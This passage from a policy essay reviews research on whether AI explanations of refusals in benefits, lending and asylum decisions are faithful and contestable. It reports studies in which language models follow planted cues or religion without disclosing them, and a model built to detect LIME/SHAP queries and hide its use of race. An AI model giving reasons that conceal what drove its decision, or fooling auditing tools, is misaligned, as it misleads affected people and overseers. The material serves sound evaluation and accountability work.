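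Outside pressure played a large part in the well-known mass corrections. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded repayments from benefit recipients and was investigated by a royal commission. It also lists a lawsuit over Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, which it links to $20 million. A routine audit would ideally find such faults years earlier, but the agency would also need a duty to reopen old cases and tell the people affected. Caputo's dossier would set thresholds for reviewing and retraining a model, but an agency could retrain the model without revisiting last year's refusals.

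The agency can also reopen cases as a group only if the errors share a cause. The other ten errors in the sample represent about 1,000 wrongly refused people, of whom the auditors have found ten. These errors might each have a different cause, such as a misread date or a confusion between two people with the same surname. If so, the agency has no group of cases to reopen, and the remaining people will have to discover the mistakes themselves and appeal.

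## Do the stated reasons report what produced the decision?

When the error in a person's case doesn't share a cause with errors in other cases, that person has only their own letter to start from. A woman who disproves the reason given in her letter has a good claim to a new decision. But if something else caused the refusal, it may cause her to be refused again.

An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still sound convincing. If an office refuses everyone whose savings exceed a limit, citing that rule is a faithful explanation. Nobody can read the factors behind a language model's output from its billions of numerical settings as they could from a written rule, so researchers mostly change the input and check whether the output and the explanation change together.

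### Planting a cue in a benefits claim

Suppose a woman claims housing support after separating from her partner, and the office asks a language model for a recommendation with reasons. The model recommends approval, citing a landlord's letter and a new electricity contract as evidence that she lives alone. A tester then adds one line to the file, "The intake officer expects a refusal", and runs it again. This time the model recommends refusal, citing the lack of a date on the landlord's letter, although the letter was also undated in the first run. If the added line changed the outcome, faithful reasons would have to mention it.

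A single changed decision could be chance, because a model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). So the tester runs 1,000 claims with and without the line about what the officer expected. If adding the line turns 80 approvals into refusals, and 20 of those refusals mention the officer's expectation, the faithfulness rate is 25 per cent. She should also run the unaltered files twice. If 10 approvals become refusals on the second run, the line probably accounts for only about 70 of the 80.

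*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiments, which tested 15 models with downloadable weights, including very large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each model answered debatable questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and received a cue about the user's leanings. The cue was either in the user's message or in a document the software had fetched, where an office's software would find it. It either described the leaning outright or left the model to infer it from e-mails, notes or browsing history.

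The researchers then looked at answers that followed the user's leaning and checked whether the model's written reasoning disclosed the tailoring. All 15 models disclosed it less often when the cue came from a fetched document (by 8 to 77 percentage points) and when they had to infer the leaning. This is a concern for case files, which software mostly reads as fetched documents. If an officer's old notes show that she rarely believes claimants who report a separation, a model might write a refusal that suits her and never mention the notes. Still, the experiment measured deference to a user's opinions, and a model may treat evidence about a claimant differently.

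*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly older models on decisions about people. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 synthetic applications, the model approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the sentence gave them a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. Two Google models approved applications written in a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 points more often, also mostly without citing the tone. These effects are small, though 3.7 points would be 3,700 decisions in 100,000 applications. Software wrote the variations, so some may have changed more than the researchers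 intended.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which showed that models follow cues, such as a suggested answer, without mentioning them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

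Young then tested 12 models on 498 exam questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models followed the hint 10,276 times and acknowledged it in 69.7 per cent of those cases, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 75 per cent this time, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the grading more generous. Grading the same responses a second way raised the overall figure to 82.6 per cent. The rates depend heavily on the test, so none of them measures how faithful language models are in general.

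The differences between types of hint are more useful. The models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but a reminder of their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5 per cent of the time. In a benefits file, the nearest equivalent to that reminder is a note that the office refused the same woman last year.

### When a reason is only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and the reasons it does give may still have contributed to the answer. They tested this by having small models answer the same question many times. In almost 90 per cent of cases where the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts. When the hint was hidden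 in the question's formatting, extra attempts made almost no difference. Some omissions therefore seem to come from choosing what to include, while others persist however often the model answers. Because the claimant gets only one letter, either kind of omission may hide the factor that decided her case.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present stronger evidence in favour of the models' explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, one model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions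 by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which removed 11 to 37 per cent of the errors.

The explanations contain information, but 5 to 15 per cent of them misled all five models that made the predictions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men, explaining that swerving to kill four women would have meant actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. An applicant who relied on that explanation would have prepared for the wrong argument.

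### From test questions to case files

None of these rates can be applied to refusal letters. An exam question has a right answer and one planted cue, whereas a case file may contain hundreds of facts, and nobody knows in advance which irrelevant one will affect the decision. Exam tests may also overstate how much models disclose. According to the LessWrong post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on…*, every Claude model it covers was more faithful when it followed a wrong hint than when it followed a right one. In a real file, a misleading cue will often point to an outcome that looks reasonable.

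The basic finding probably carries over. An irrelevant fact can change the outcome, and the model can then justify the decision with a respectable reason from elsewhere in the file. When the decision requires judgment, the file nearly always contains such a reason.

A refusal letter also corresponds to a model's final answer, which tends to disclose less than the working text before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words connected with the hint and found them only in the working text in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 influenced cases, and only in the final answer in 0.5 per cent. The true gap is probably smaller, because the search included ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", which a longer text is more likely to contain by chance. Still, an agency that keeps only the letter may lose the only text that showed the influence. It may never have had the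 working text, since many of the newest models show users only a summary of it, as the LessWrong post also notes.

Ordering the software to disclose everything is not a reliable solution. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found that 11 models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7 per cent of trials, including trials where the hint had no effect. When Mehta instructed the models to look for and report hints, they did so every time, but they also reported hints in 68.2 per cent of trials that contained none. An office that told its software to list every influence on a refusal might send claimants partly invented lists.

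A tester can instead check the stated reason directly by supplying whatever it says was missing. Rastogi (2026) did this with small models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* When a model said it had rejected an option because the description lacked some fact, Rastogi added the fact and asked again. In the housing claim, the tester would replace the landlord's undated letter with a dated one. She would also need a control, such as an irrelevant document of the same length, because any change to a file might alter the outcome. In one set of Rastogi's tests, the missing fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did, but this did not hold up with other models or with more options. The clearest effect came from irrelevant sentences, which changed the choice more when Rastogi added them to the option the model had rejected by name. A claimant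 who wins after sending the missing document therefore can't be sure that its contents changed the outcome.

Such tests can be cheap. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had software investigate odd behaviour in models by editing the prompt and running each version 30 times, at about $1 to $2 per investigation. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none improved predictions of which edits would matter. For now, an agency that wants to know why its model recommended a refusal does better to rerun the file with changes than to use such tools.

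All these tests assume that the model took part in the decision. If it only drafted a letter for an officer who had already refused the claim, or wrote up another program's score, as in Pasquale and Malgieri's disability example, it has no grounds of its own to report. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

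### Simple accounts of a complicated score

For scoring models, agencies and lenders can use methods that explain one result in simple terms. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of an applicant's data and obtains a score for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original data, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP uses a game theory formula that divides a joint result among players, treating the facts about the applicant as the players. It adds the facts in different orders and averages how much each one changes the score. It fills in the facts it has not yet added with values from a comparison group, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes.

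Suppose a lender's model gives applicants 100 points, or 60 if they have both missed a payment and recently moved. One applicant has done both, and the comparison group has done neither. The missed payment does not change the score when SHAP adds it first and lowers it by 40 points when SHAP adds it second, so SHAP attributes the average, a 20-point reduction, to the missed payment. It attributes the other 20 points to the move.

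If everyone in the comparison group has recently moved but never missed a payment, the missed payment lowers the score by 40 points in either order, and the move doesn't lower it at all. If everyone in the group has instead missed a payment but not recently moved, the result is reversed. LIME would assign each fact between 20 and 40 points, depending on how heavily it counts the closest copies. These results differ even though the applicant and the model are the same and all the arithmetic is correct.

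Because methods make different comparisons, they can disagree even when each is applied correctly. Some of the variation is more arbitrary. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites findings that LIME's results vary with its random sampling, and that SHAP's depend on how the data represent a fact, such as whether age is given in years or in brackets. It adds that practitioners settle disagreements between methods by ad hoc rules of thumb.

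This lets a lender choose a comparison group that suits it. An address can reveal a lot about someone's ethnicity, so a lender might prefer not to discuss it. By comparing the applicant with people who have all moved, the lender can truthfully report that the method assigned the whole loss to her missed payment. Bordt and colleagues (2022) warned of this in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, which concerns explanations between parties with opposing interests. The paper gives a technical basis for Metikoš's complaint that companies select their own explanations. An agency could reduce the risk by fixing the method, its settings and the comparison group before it decides any cases, although it might still choose ones that suit it.

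A dishonest body could go further and design its model to fool the explanation method. LIME and SHAP both query the model about artificial people, some of whom look unlike anyone real, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that recognised these queries. It judged real people by race and the artificial ones by something harmless, so the explanations largely hid the role of race. A company can also give the explanation method a different model from the one it uses on customers. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that explanations of this kind can't rule out such deception, and recommends readable models or audits that inspect the model itself. An explanation that shows nothing suspicious therefore doesn't prove that the model is fair, though a suspicious one can justify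 an investigation.

Even if the lender is honest, an applicant who refutes the explanation may still have the same score, as in the disability example. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation challenges only an approximation that a different system built.

### People reconstruct their reasons too

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out a plausible cause for their behaviour instead of observing the real one.

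Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used a hidden swap to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified the choice with features that only the rejected face had.

Shoppers choosing between identical stockings had no good reason to report, whereas an official who applies an income limit probably knows why she refused. Even the shoppers' explanation that "the knit seemed better" may be true but incomplete, if people look from left to right and tend to favour the last pair. Zaman and Srivastava argue much the same about models. But an officer judging whether a student will go home after the course is more like the shoppers. She may sincerely cite the study plan when a tiring morning or the previous file made the difference.

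This weakens the demand that every letter accurately report what caused a decision, because officials can't reliably meet it and a court could seldom check whether they had. But judges have rarely had to rely on an official's word about why she decided as she did. In *Khosravi* the judge compared the reasons with the student's file, and in the census case the Supreme Court compared them with internal documents. Caputo describes records and reason-giving as substitutes for reviewing expert decisions directly, which judges often could not do. If people and models both reconstruct their reasons, an independent record becomes more important.

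A model with a quirk would apply it to every claimant and might apply it again on reconsideration, whereas a second officer may not share the first one's quirks. But an agency can rerun altered files through software, which makes it easier to test whether the stated reasons are faithful than it is with officials, so the agency has little excuse for not trying.

### A valid ground and a false one

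Suppose the housing letter instead gives the reason that the woman's savings exceed the limit. If they do, and the rules leave no discretion, that is a valid ground for refusal. The model may have reacted to the intake officer's line instead, which would make the stated reason unfaithful, but an honest officer would also have had to refuse her.

If her savings are below the limit, the stated ground is false, but it may still be a faithful report of what produced the refusal. Perhaps a summary turned €1,900 into €19,000 and that error led to the refusal. She can disprove the ground with a bank statement, without knowing anything about the model.

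The faithfulness of the stated reasons matters most when the file could support either decision. The landlord's undated letter is real, and an officer could lawfully give it some weight. The woman can't show that the reason is false, yet the model approved when given the same evidence without the officer's line. Only a rerun would reveal this. If the hidden factor is one the law forbids, such as religion, the decision may be unlawful even though the stated ground could have justified it.

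False reasons are common in some tests. About 32 per cent of the specific rejections in Rastogi's pilot included a false claim that a fact was missing from the text, an error that anyone with the text could catch.

A reason can also be true, valid and faithful but omit another ground for the decision. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 models explain refusals under fixed rules, including those for US food aid, student aid and public housing. One family had assets above the $100,000 limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which made it ineligible. A small Google model named the assets and cited the correct regulation but didn't mention the home. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the office will still refuse it because of the home.

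For 37 per cent of the explanations that covered at least one true reason in full, an applicant who changed everything cited would still have been refused. The strongest models usually avoided this problem, but when four or more independent grounds applied, six of the nine most capable set-ups avoided it less than 80 per cent of the time.

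## Does an explanation let a person show that a decision is wrong?

When a housing office refuses a family for having too many assets, the family can accept the decision, reduce its assets and apply again. Researchers call this recourse. But if the office wrongly counted a grandmother's savings as the family's own, the family should contest the decision instead. To do that, it needs evidence of the mistake, which advice on how to qualify next time may not contain.

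Computer scientists have mostly worked on recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, think this is mainly because nobody had defined contesting precisely enough to build tools for it. They add that lenders and agencies have little reason to provide evidence against themselves. Their definition covers software that estimates a probability and compares it with a threshold, as many lenders' systems do.

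### What counts as a mistaken refusal

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't observe this in advance, so it estimates the probability of repayment from facts such as income and debt. Suppose it approves anyone whose probability is above 0.80. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish between the decision the lender actually makes and two standards for judging it:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve the applicant if she will in fact repay. "Normative" refers here to the lender's own aim, whether or not that aim is fair.
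- The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if her true probability of repaying, given the true facts about her, is above 0.80.
- The actual decision is to approve her if the model's estimate, given the facts on record, is above 0.80.

The two standards can give very different results. If the lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a true probability of repaying of 0.74, every refusal is epistemically correct. Yet about 74 of the applicants would have repaid, so those refusals are normatively wrong. Nobody can tell which ones they are, because none of the applicants gets a loan.

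An applicant could argue that 0.80 is too strict. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such arguments aside because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation, and they want grounds that a lender must accept on its own principles. By those principles, the lender can go wrong in two ways. The model's estimate of the probability may be wrong, or the facts on record may be false.

### The misrecorded income

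Suppose an applicant earns €38,000 a year but the lender has recorded €28,000. The model gives her a probability of 0.74, and the lender refuses her. With her true income, the model would have given 0.83, and she would have got the loan.

The lender could tell her that a higher income would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation is true, but it misleads her because she will naturally think that the lender considers €38,000 too little. She might then look for a better-paid job or give up. If the lender adds that €35,000 would have been enough, she can work out that something is wrong, since she already earns more. But the lender might instead tell her only that it would have approved a smaller loan. That may be just as true, but it gives her no hint of the error.

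If the lender instead tells her that it used an income of €28,000, she sees the mistake and can prove it with a payslip. She still hasn't shown that the refusal was wrong, because the model might have given 0.78 even on her true income. To find out, somebody has to run the application again with the correct figure. When the result is 0.83, the lender can defend the refusal only by arguing that its own model is unreliable. She may default, as about 17 in 100 borrowers with that probability would, but the lender accepts that risk with everyone it approves at 0.83.

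Applicants usually know only the data they entered. A lender may also hold an outdated job status or a court judgment against someone with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to show applicants the data used in the decision and let them try a limited number of other inputs, which they call "what-if" access.

Seeing the recorded facts helps with more than scores. Kémy Adé's letter listed the wrong duties. If she had been told only that more relevant experience would have changed the result, she might have looked for another job.

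### An error somewhere nearby

Many researchers hoped that applicants could find a model's mistakes by comparing explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in a model they trained on 1,000 German credit records. The model rejected an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a model's results, also indicated that asking for more money helped.

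An explanation showing that an almost identical application for a larger loan would have been approved does not prove that the refusal was wrong. The two applications should get the same answer, so the model is probably wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be approving the larger loan. In a slightly simplified version of their counterexample, a lender approves anyone whose estimated probability of repaying is above 0.50. One applicant has a true probability of 0.20, the model gives her 0.40, and the lender refuses her. A very similar applicant has a true probability of 0.26, but the model gives him 0.52 and he gets the loan. The counterfactual explanation correctly shows that a small change would have got her approved, but the error it exposes is his approval, because his true probability is also below 0.50.

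An explanation gives "somewhere contestability" when it shows that the model decides wrongly for someone similar to the applicant. LIME may show even less. Suppose it indicates that a higher income lowers an applicant's chances, because the model's probability drops from 0.95 to 0.90 as income rises. If income should only help, the model has misjudged the probability for someone similar to the applicant. But both figures are above the 0.80 cutoff, so every decision may still be right. Even the conclusion that a probability is wrong holds only if LIME's simple sum matches the model closely enough.

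A third method, Anchors, looks for a few facts that almost guarantee the model's result whatever the other facts are. It might report that the model refuses nearly everyone who has an overdrawn account and wants a loan for more than 31 months. An applicant with large savings could object that savings like hers should be enough to get the loan. If she is right, the model wrongly refuses some people who have large savings and an overdrawn account and want a long loan, though the explanation alone doesn't prove that she is one of them.

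All this relies on common sense, which is sometimes wrong. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and very high earners may have irregular incomes that make them riskier.

The German example came from a model that the researchers had deliberately allowed to grow too complex. It was right in 68 per cent of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent. A competent lender's model would probably produce fewer such absurdities, so its customers would have even less evidence for challenging a refusal. The logical point holds for both kinds of model. But the researchers' standard is demanding, because it requires an explanation to be enough to overturn the refusal. If a borrower could have had the loan by asking for 38 more, that is surely a reason for somebody to look at the file again.

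### Evidence that could reverse the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence besides false data as grounds for reversing a decision. One is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so the lender could have produced many other models that perform about as well. Suppose it trains 100 of them and gives each the applicant's correct data, and 60 refuse her while 40 approve her. Only one answer is epistemically correct, so either 40 or 60 of the models are wrong about her, and a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong.

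This seriously weakens the lender's position, unless the lender has a reason to prefer the model it used. But it would be premature to conclude that she should get the loan, because sixty models still rejected her application and the paper sets no level of disagreement at which a lender must reverse its decision.

All 100 models could also agree and be wrong if they learned from the same skewed records. Disagreement among them is a better reason to have a person examine the application than to approve it automatically. The applicant can't produce this evidence herself, because the lender has to train the other models. Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to choose them at random, without regard to her data, so that it can't pick ones that agree with the refusal.

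A person can also contest a decision with evidence that the software never considered. If a detection tool leads a school to accuse a student of cheating, she can produce her handwritten notes and the version history of her essay. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the tool looked at, but it no longer is once the school has seen this evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that ideal predictions based on more evidence lead to no more wrong decisions on average than ideal predictions based on less. In practice, a lender's model may have no field for a signed contract for a better job, so nobody can calculate how much the contract raises the probability of repayment. The applicant then has to persuade an official, which Freiesleben and colleagues concede often becomes a negotiation.

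They argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all this evidence, since its right to express a point of view could cover new documents and its right to an explanation could cover what-if queries. They also think a lender can't satisfy the right to contest with the usual explanation methods alone. This is stricter than the suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a counterfactual might be enough. *Beyond Explanation* likewise argues that someone who understands a decision perfectly still needs evidence to challenge it, and adds that she needs somewhere to bring the challenge. For example, a platform may tell a user exactly when it removed a post and still offer no appeal.

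### When a counterfactual is enough to start a review

Huang and Grote (2026) propose a less demanding test in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They require only enough information to trigger a review of a decision, not enough to overturn it. By that standard, the borrower who should have asked for 38 more probably has grounds for a review.

The two papers agree about false data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. The bank's figures may be out of date, but a counterfactual would reveal this only if it happened to concern an outdated one. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply check its record with her.

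Huang and Grote are more hopeful about using explanations to show discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out. A model that penalises women may predict repayment accurately, so a refusal can be epistemically correct and still unlawful. A counterfactual can be strong evidence of this kind of wrong. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's software rejects Kenji, who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The employer can truthfully tell him about the year of experience, which is useful for recourse, but he needs the counterfactual about race to contest the decision. Recourse depends on facts that people can change, which excludes most evidence of discrimination.

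One counterfactual therefore rarely serves both purposes, and checking for discrimination may require many counterfactuals. A model might treat white women and Black men fairly by this test but still reject a Black woman it would have accepted if she were a white man. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

A counterfactual can also help someone work out which missing evidence to send. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model classes Yaojun, a vegan, as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have done so if he ate meat, presumably because vegans often get too little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. If he knows enough about iron and fatigue to make the connection, he can see from the explanation why his diagnosis matters, though the explanation doesn't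 prove the prediction wrong.

Huang and Grote would let people choose their own counterfactuals and query the model several times, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. This resembles the what-if access in the other paper, and both proposals would limit the number of queries. Huang and Grote explain that unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Case workers also cost money, and people who are already well off may be better at using what they learn to game the system.

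The papers differ most over whether the lender will cooperate. Freiesleben and colleagues assume a lender that wants to correct its mistakes, and leave conflicts of interest to future work. Huang and Grote expect the lender to choose whichever explanation suits it. An experiment in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) gives some support to their view. Participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An explanation that exposes a wrong decision may therefore achieve little if only the lender can ask for it.

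Neither paper deals with a language model that reads a whole file and helps an official decide. Such a file has no fixed list of fields, so the closest thing to a recorded income is the sentence about income in the model's summary. Seeing that summary would often help applicants more than a polished explanation of why their applications failed.

### Experiments with imagined refusals

Experiments on explanations rarely test whether people can find a mistake. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to act as the bank's legal consultant and assess explanations of a refused credit application. They contacted about thirty experts, nine of whom completed the questionnaire, and conducted six interviews. Each expert saw explanations for two customers the model had classed as high-risk, one rightly and one wrongly. The explanations included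 SHAP charts, counterfactual examples and simple rules.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their answers differed little between the two customers, so the researchers combined them. Nine people are too few to rule out a difference, and the experts were assessing the explanations for the bank instead of trying to win an appeal. Still, if specialists in data protection law struggle with these explanations, most customers will too.

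The most direct evidence on willingness to contest comes from an older paper, *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*. John-Mathews (2021) asked 800 people to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. Half of them learned that the model used sex as an input and received the details of a woman it would have approved if she had been a man. Among those who got no further explanation, 58 per cent wanted to contest the refusal, compared with 37 per cent of those who learned that a smaller or shorter loan would have been approved. TheLatter group was also less likely to write critical comments (38 per cent, compared with 55 per cent).

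The counterfactual may have drawn people's attention to the loan and away from the discrimination. John-Mathews warns that companies testing explanations on their customers will tend to choose the kind that provokes the least criticism. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Of twelve comparisons against giving no explanation, only the drop in critical comments was statistically significant. The drop in willingness to contest was not (p = 0.1). Surprisingly, a points table that openly gave women fewer points than men left willingness to contest almost unchanged, at 55 per cent.

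More recent studies mostly measure attitudes. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports an online experiment about loans in which both explanations and a way to appeal made the process seem fairer. Louafi surveyed representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six algorithmic systems and found that a plain explanation made people slightly more willing to let such systems decide. Neither result shows that people can contest decisions better.

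Yurrita Semperena also interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, and concluded that people's ability to contest a decision depends on officials and others who help them. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025) similarly describes contesting as cooperative work. Both fit Huang and Grote's argument for case workers and suggest that experiments on people alone at a screen miss much of how appeals succeed.

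A more basic limitation of imagined refusals is that participants can't discover errors in the lender's records, because whatever the scenario states about them is true by definition. A participant told to imagine that she earns €28,000 has no payslip showing €38,000, so the experiment leaves out the evidence that would help a real applicant most. Ticking a box to say that she would contest the decision also takes little effort, whereas a real appeal may take weeks and require documents the applicant has lost.

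Researchers could come closer to answering this question by asking participants for facts about their own lives, then misstating one of those facts in some of the refusals. They could compare how many people find the error when shown the recorded facts with how many find it when given a counterfactual explanation. To learn whether better letters lead to more successful appeals, an agency would have to randomly vary its real letters and follow each case to its outcome.

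### Empty and one-sided explanations

Psychologists have long suspected that people respond to being given a reason, whatever it says. Researchers call an explanation "placebic" if it looks like a reason but contains no useful information, such as "we refused your application because it did not meet our criteria". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with placebic explanations. In one, people agreed with an AI system more when it gave a placebic explanation than when it gave none. In another, by Bingjie Liu, placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. If this holds for refusals, an empty reason generated by software may be more persuasive when it carries an official's name.

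Other results suggest the opposite. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations never raised the trust people reported, and that adding one to a very accurate system lowered it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations and spent more time looking at them and less at the shift plan, but didn't accept significantly more of the AI's advice. The researchers suggest that the explanations served as reassurance, much like placebic ones. Since acceptance didn't change significantly, this interpretation is at most plausible.

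Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested fluent explanations more carefully in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high school graduates an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to check. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different explanations or none.

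| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. The one-sided argument, which supported the AI's answer, raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four judgements in 100, which could easily be chance, and raised acceptance of right answers by much more. It is more troubling that in 83 per cent of cases people said this argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the working text from the model that had produced the answer in only 56.5 per cent of cases.

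A refused applicant differs from these participants because she wants the decision to be wrong and may know facts that refute it. But a refusal letter normally argues only one side, and an agency could cheaply have a model add the best case against the refusal. This would not help the woman with the misrecorded income if the model based both arguments on the recorded figure of €28,000.

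## Do human reviewers catch false or missing reasons?

Agencies that use language models nearly always promise that an official checks the output. If officials caught most errors, refused applicants would have much less to worry about. Adé received the same promise in the letter that listed robot panels among her duties, but one letter can't show how often such checks fail. The fullest public evidence comes from the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, which now uses language models on asylum claims.

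### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

The transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns it into a short document for the caseworker who decides the claim. The other tool, Asylum Policy Search, works like a chatbot. If a caseworker asks how Iran treats Christian converts, it finds and summarises the relevant parts of the department's country notes. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that caseworkers everywhere have had the policy search since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026. The group identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

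Both tools write new text, so both can distort a refusal. If a summary omits a death threat, the caseworker may write that the claimant described no specific danger. If a policy answer omits a paragraph about corrupt police, she may write that the claimant could have asked the police for protection.

### A pilot without the worst summaries

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes how two decision-making units tried the summaries in 2024, in two eight-week rounds. Sixty caseworkers used them in the first round and 45 in the second, and each round had a comparison group of 15. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In a separate trial in two other units, the policy search saved 37 minutes per case.

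Technical specialists checked every summary before any went to caseworkers. They removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The department later checked a sample of decisions and found about the same proportion satisfactory with and without the tool. This is mildly reassuring about the summaries that remained. But because caseworkers never saw the removed summaries, it doesn't show whether they would have caught the problems in them.

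Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey after the first round. Of these, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23 per cent were not fully confident in it. For the policy search, 79 per cent of 39 respondents were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, and 5 per cent were not. None of the caseworkers interviewed about the summary tool thought the summaries had influenced a decision. They could be wrong, as the shoppers in the stocking experiment were when they denied that position had influenced them.

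The Home Office called the pilots small and recommended a full evaluation after any rollout. Outsiders have had little chance to examine them more closely. In June 2026, in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the UK's information regulator upheld the department's refusal to release more information about the pilots.

### Forty-five failures in 203 checks

Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, after the rollout. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an account of the group's full report, puts the failure rate at 22 per cent. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 summaries passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. Specialists then rechecked 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and failed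 30. Counting only those 30 as failures gives a rate of about 15 per cent of the 203, still well above the pilot's 9 per cent.

In September, the department told a requester that a summary fails if a specialist considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it a score of 2 or below for consistency with the facts. Relevance, one of the form's three other criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. A specialist might still call a summary useless because of a serious omission, but the definition doesn't require this. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries for missing information, so the pilot and live failure rates measure different things, and the live rate may well miss more omissions.

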